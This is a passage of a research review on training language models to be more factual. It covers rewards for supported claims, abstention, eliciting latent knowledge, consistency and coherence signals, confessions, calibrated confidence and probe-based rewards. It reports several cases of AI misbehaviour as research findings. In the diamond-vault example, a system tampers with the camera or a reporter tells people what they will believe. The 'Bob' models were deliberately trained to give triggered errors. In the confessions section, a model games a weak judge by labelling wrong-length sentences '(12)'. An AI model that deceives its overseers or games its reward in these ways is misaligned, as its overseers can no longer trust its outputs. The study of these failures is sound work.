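| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Reward for having no contradictions | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality, as judged by a language model, made long replies less factual, which agrees with the evidence that quality judgements can overlook errors. Rewarding the share of supported claims reduced errors but encouraged vague or irrelevant statements that were easy to support. With the all-or-nothing reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the reduction was in unsupported claims.

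However, more than a third of the claims in its long replies were still unsupported. This may be partly because the reward penalises only contradictions, so an invented detail that none of the retrieved passages mentions goes unpenalised. Such details are especially likely in answers about obscure people, because there are few documents to contradict them.

### Whether abstaining models lose knowledge

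A model might abstain more because training has damaged its knowledge. To check this, Chen and colleagues tested their model both with permission to abstain and with an instruction to give its best guess. Of all the questions in PopQA, which cover people, places and works, the model abstained on 55.2% and answered 18.0% correctly when it was allowed to abstain. When it had to guess, it answered 20.6% correctly, about the same as before training (20.2%). The 2.6-point difference suggests that it would have correctly answered only about 5% of the questions it abstained on. This is an estimate, because the two tests used different prompts.

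On GPQA, which has four options per question, the same calculation gives about 17% for the abstained questions, no better than random guessing. The model had therefore kept its knowledge and abstained mainly on questions where it had little. Training can thus make a model's answers match its knowledge more closely, at least in models of this size. The result doesn't establish whether the model abstains based on a signal about its own knowledge or a learned estimate of which questions are hard for any model.

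## Rewards drawn from a model's own knowledge

The rewards in these trials came mainly from answer keys and retrieved documents, so they work only where someone has already written down the answer. If a model's hidden states contain information that its replies leave out, developers could try to reward the model for reporting that information, but they would need a way to check whether it had done so.

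### Two reporters that fit the same data

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the model must have represented the replacement or tampering in some form. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train such a model to report what it has represented.

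The obvious method is to add a component, the reporter, that reads the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label the cases they understand, and the reporter is trained to match their labels. But two very different reporters would match them. The "direct translator" converts the model's representation of the vault into an answer. The "human simulator" predicts what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

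If people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss, so training favours neither. They differ only on cases that people can't judge. If a doctored video hides the theft of the diamond, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. Labelling mistakes make training favour the simulator. For example, if people mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 980.

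The same applies to a chatbot trained on human judgements of its answers. It could learn to give either the true answer or the answer raters will believe, and these differ when raters share a misconception or can't check the answer.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so their argument doesn't show that real models usually become simulators. They think a reporter might well learn to translate, because the model has already inferred what is happening in the vault.

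*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studied models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained on the models' hidden states usually recovered the correct answer even when the output was wrong, especially in the middle layers. This is encouraging, but the researchers trained these errors into models that already had the relevant knowledge. When a model invents a fact because it never learned the right one, its hidden states contain no right answer to recover.

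### Agreement between repeated answers

A model's answers to a repeated question tend to agree more when they are right, so their agreement can serve as a training signal without a human judge. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used this signal to train models that wrote biographies and answered medical questions. GPT-3.5 split each reply into single claims and turned each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A model then answered each question 20 times. A claim's score was the share of those answers in the largest matching group, and a reply's score was the average of its claims' scores.

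The researchers then paired replies to the same prompt and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other and needs no separate reward model. Ten biographies for each of 296 people gave 45 pairs per person, or up to 13,320 in all. For comparison, they trained other models on pairs in which each reply was scored by how many of its claims a Wikipedia article supported.

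The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per reply, as judged by an automatic check against Wikipedia.

| Model | Training signal | Biographies, right | Biographies, wrong | Medical, right | Medical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 1 7B | Agreement | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 1 7B | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
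| Llama 2 7B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Agreement | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

Training on agreement removed more than half of the wrong claims from biographies, but Llama 1 also lost nearly a quarter of its right claims, and its medical answers contained slightly more errors than before. The paper's headline figures come from training on the Wikipedia signal, which reduced the error rate by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical answers compared with the chat version of Llama 2. Training on agreement reduced it by 39% and 19%.

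The signal also didn't always come from the model being trained. All the repeated answers came from Llama 1, even those that Tian and colleagues used to train Llama 2.

The score is also odd because it doesn't depend on whether the claim matches the model's most common answer. Suppose a biography gives Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1951, while 15 of the 20 repeated answers give 1955. The claim still scores 0.75 (15/20), even though it contradicts the model's usual answer. So the training may teach a model to write about matters on which its answers are consistent, without teaching it to give the consistent answer.

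Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, combined a probe with a measure of agreement among a model's answers. They first showed that a linear probe on a question's last token could predict whether a model knew the answer, with a peak accuracy above 85% in most settings. They tested only the easier cases, questions on which all five of a model's answers scored clearly well or clearly badly.

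Their training method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), adds up four scores for each reply: its similarity to the model's other replies, the probe's rating of the question, and two measures of its similarity to the correct answer. The method uses these totals to sort the questions into known, unknown and mixed. It ranks a factual answer above an expression of uncertainty on known questions, and an expression of uncertainty above a hallucination on unknown ones. A reward model learns these rankings, and its scores then serve as the reward for training the language model with reinforcement learning.

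Four of the five models improved on TruthfulQA, by 0.8 to 5.4 percentage points, and Llama 2 13B fell by 0.6. Since two of the four scores require the correct answer, we can't tell from these results how much the models' own signals contributed. For every model, the reward model was least accurate (58% to 78%) on the mixed questions, which the language model answered correctly only some of the time. A method for expressing existing knowledge can help most on those questions.

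### Coherence among many labels

A model can repeat the same falsehood 20 times, but it may be harder to fit that falsehood into a large set of other judgements. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for true–false labels that fit together in this way. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, and looks for the labels with the highest score

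U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

Here *xᵢ* is a claim, *yᵢ* is its label, and P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to that label given the other labeled claims. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose we label "Paris is the capital of France" true, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" true, and "Seville is the capital of Spain" false. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when given the other two labelled claims, the log probabilities sum to 3 ln 0.9, or about −0.32. The labels true, false and true follow no pattern the model has learned, so each might get a probability of only 0.3, for a sum of about −3.6. Labelling all three claims true could also score well on predictability, but the second term penalises it because Madrid and Seville can't both be the capital of Spain.

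Contrast-consistent search also used consistency, but only between the two answers to each question, and many features besides truth satisfy that condition. ICM looks for labels that follow one concept across the whole set. The labels are also words whose meaning the model has already learned, which helps it avoid swapping true and false.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and then takes one claim at a time. For each claim, it chooses the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score so that it can recover from early mistakes, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

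The researchers then fine-tuned models on the resulting labels. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B classified 90.9% of the supplied answers correctly, compared with 92.0% after fine-tuning on the true labels and 63.0% for a probe found by contrast-consistent search. On checking maths solutions with the 8-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 77.0%, 78.1% and 67.0%. The results looked so good that the researchers suspected they had accidentally trained on the true labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

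The TruthfulQA result bears directly on the human simulator problem because the benchmark's questions target common misconceptions, so labels that followed popular belief would have been wrong on many of them. The labels seem to have followed truth, or something close to it such as informed opinion, more closely than popular belief. But these misconceptions are famous, and web text contains their corrections. Wen and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the benchmark was in Llama's pretraining data. And the model judged answers supplied in the test, which is easier than producing its own.

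ICM fails when the pretrained model has no suitable concept. In a test designed to be impossible, the researchers paired poems so that the "better" one always mentioned the sun, but asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues put labelled examples in the prompts of Llama models, without further training. The models did better with ICM's labels than with labels that had the same number of errors placed at random. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's understanding of the task. If so, the errors in ICM's labels are probably the model's own mistakes, and fine-tuning on those labels could reinforce them.

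*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory consistent with this. It treats coherence as regularization, a preference for simple explanations over ones that fit noise. A set of answers counts as simple if the pretrained model gives it a high joint probability. The justification is that a pretrained model is the best practical approximation to the process that produced its data. But that process also produced widespread falsehoods, which would count as simple too.

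ICM has also worked at a commercial scale. Wen and colleagues used a variant to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. These scores came from a different reward model, so they don't establish that the assistant stated fewer falsehoods.

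### Separate rewards for self-reports

If admitting an error lowers a model's reward, training discourages the admission. Researchers at OpenAI avoid this problem with a second output, called a confession. As Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, the model first answers as usual, then writes a report that states what the answer had to achieve, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer.

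Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should still earn more reward than lying, even though the judge can be fooled. Suppose the judge accepts a false denial half the time. An honest admission then earns more on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time. It probably will, because an admission identifies the fault, and confirming a fault is much easier than finding every fault in an answer without help.

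They tested this with a judge that counted words badly. One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge often accepted this. During training, the judge became worse at detecting such failures in the answers, while the confessions became nearly 100% accurate under the same weak judge.

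Hallucinations are a less favourable case for confessions. Barak and colleagues report that models are less likely to confess honestly when confusion, rather than intentional misbehaviour, caused the original failure. A model might well admit to inventing a court case to satisfy a request, but if it has learned a false date, it will report that the date is right, and a judge without an answer key may agree. A confession also comes after the answer, so it helps a reader only if the product displays it or acts on it.

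Stated confidence is another kind of self-report. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to attach a confidence to every sentence. RLCR rewards confidence that matches accuracy, but this method mainly rewards confidence that matches how consistently the model makes the same claim across samples. Smaller parts of the reward depend on format, correctness, and the match between confidence and accuracy, so the training still needs an answer key.

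Their new element asks the model to predict how well it has done. Let F be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the measured consistency, and let F̂ be the model's own prediction of that share. The accuracy of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)².

If a reply's confidence scores are more faithful than the group average, the training multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose three of four sentences are close, so F is 0.75. If the model predicted an F of 0.70, Z is almost 1 and the multiplier is about 2. If it predicted 0.15, Z is 0.64 and the multiplier is 1.64. Accurate self-assessment therefore gets somewhat more reinforcement, but only when the reply already did well on the main task.

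The researchers trained models on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested them on ten datasets. In the table, a faithfulness of 1 means stated confidence matches consistency perfectly. The Brier score compares consistency with correctness, and a lower score is better.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
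| Llama 3.1 8B | With self-prediction | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without self-prediction | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | With self-prediction | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The paper's claim that self-prediction brings gains of "up to 63%" comes from Qwen. The gain for Llama was about 9%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with prompts designed to improve faithfulness, scored 0.61 and 0.70, based on their hedging words rather than numerical scores. Versions of the trained models that expressed uncertainty in words scored 0.82 and 0.83.

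Llama's results also show that confidence can become more faithful without becoming a better guide to the truth. Adding self-prediction made Llama's stated confidence match its consistency more closely, but its consistency became a worse predictor of whether it was right (a Brier score of 0.26, against 0.20 without self-prediction).

### Probes as rewards

The most direct way to reward what hidden states contain is to compute the reward from them. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* with Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned Google model. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal computation of neural networks. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), has four stages.

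1. As the model writes a long reply, one probe marks each stretch of text that makes a single checkable claim. A second probe estimates the chance that the claim is a hallucination.
2. When this estimate is high enough, the model sees its claim again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes the retraction or correction.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings of how readable and relevant the text is, which the original Gemma supplies.
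4. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The main run lasted 360 steps.

Retractions are easier to learn than corrections because the model only has to identify a doubtful claim and express uncertainty, without replacing the claim with a true one. A model could therefore learn to make only retractions. To prevent this, the training adjusts the rewards to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

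The probes read Gemma's hidden states, but their training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model. Gemini extracted the claims from Gemma's replies and used web search to label each one as supported or not. It also graded the sample retractions and corrections used to train the two reward probes. Obeso and colleagues, whose prompts the Goodfire team used, had found that such probes also work on text from other models, so these probes may partly detect the kinds of claims that models often get wrong.

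The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge for the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

Training against a signal can make it less reliable, so Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose hidden states the training couldn't change. After training, the responses selected with the probes were equally good whether the probes ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. The researchers say this might not hold with more training.

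#### What the 58% consists of

The whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations on held-out prompts than the original Gemma. The breakdown below shows this reduction per 100 hallucinations the original model would have produced.

- The trained model produced 10 fewer without any help from the probes.
- Placing retractions and corrections in the text as the model wrote it prevented another 35, because later sentences built on fewer errors and perhaps became more cautious.
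- The retractions and corrections themselves resolved 13, as a net figure.

The remaining 42 stayed in the text. Only the first 10 reflect a change in what the model writes unaided, so training on hidden states did not make Gemma 58% less likely to hallucinate. The 58% reduction also depends on sampling 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to pick the best.

Much of the largest part, the 35 points, doesn't come from training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a company post on the same work, reports a 24.9% in-context reduction for the original model when the system inserted its retractions and corrections into the text. Training and better selection can therefore account for only about 10 of the 35 points. With the monitoring probes and these insertions, the original model reached an overall reduction similar to the 31% that the trained model achieved without insertions.

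The 10% is small but seems real. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per reply as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't just become vaguer. Gemini rated the trained model's replies better than the original's about half the time (50.9%). Most scores on standard benchmarks moved by a point or less, although MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

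Gemini also judged the final results, using the same tools that had produced the training labels. If Gemini systematically mistakes obscure true claims for hallucinations, the probes will have learned the same mistake and the evaluation will score it as correct. The researchers audited samples by hand to reduce this risk. They also report that repeated insertions occasionally made a reply break down completely.

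#### What the probes missed

During the test, the monitoring probes caught 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's replies. Of those, Gemma corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%. Overall, it corrected about 12% of its hallucinations and properly retracted about 20%. When the system inserted responses into the text, about 15% of the flagged claims were actually supported.

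A comparison with self-grading gives some evidence that the hidden states contained information Gemma didn't express. The researchers drew 256 responses from the original model to each hallucination and selected the best, once with the probes and once by asking Gemma to rate them from 1 to 10. The probes' choices were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often. The probes had been trained on Gemini's grades, while Gemma rated the responses without that training, so some of this gap may come from the training and not from hidden knowledge.

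Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use such information when it writes. The model may not have identified the task as factual, since people also ask for fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded fluent but made-up answers. Or the part of the network that checks facts may be poorly connected to the part that produces them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

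### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

A model's own signals are least useful when the model is consistently wrong. Suppose it names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace in 18 of 20 answers. Scoring claims by agreement would give this false claim 0.9, and a true claim made in only 12 answers 0.6. Training on those scores would favour a biography containing the false claim over an otherwise identical one containing the true claim. A reward for faithful confidence would encourage the model to state 90% confidence in Chicago, and a confession that reported no error would still be honest.

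Coherence is more likely to help in this case. If the set of claims also contains "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu", the rule against contradictions prevents both that claim and the Chicago claim from being labelled true, and the model may favour Honolulu when the two appear together. In the Volvo example, a probe ranked the right answers first after the model had processed them, although the model almost never produced them. Some confident errors may therefore be failures of recall that disappear when the right answer is in the input. For those errors, a reward drawn from the model's own judgements could improve its answers. If the model still favours Chicago when both claims are present, coherent labels will mark the false claim as true.

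Probes trained on outside labels don't depend on the model's opinion in the same way, so they could learn that certain kinds of confident claim are often false, provided the hidden states differ between the true and false ones. Cheang and colleagues found little difference in hidden states between true claims and errors that rest on strong associations. Prasad and colleagues don't say whether the 44% of hallucinations that their monitor missed were mostly such errors. Sorting the missed errors by how consistently Gemma repeats them would be a simple way to find out.

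The comparison by Tian and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much outside information helps. In Llama 2's medical answers, 30% of the claims were wrong after training based on agreement among the model's own answers, and 22% were wrong after training based on checks against Wikipedia. In biographies, the figures were 15% and 11%. Some of the difference may come from errors that the model repeats across its answers, which only an outside source can expose. But the evaluation used the same kind of Wikipedia check as the second training method, which probably exaggerates the gap.

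Developers could combine the two sources and pay for an outside check only on some claims. Prasad and colleagues propose using a more expensive verifier when a probe's score is uncertain. This would cost less than checking every claim, but it would miss false claims that the probe scores as very likely to be true. To find those, developers would also have to check a random sample of the high-scoring claims.
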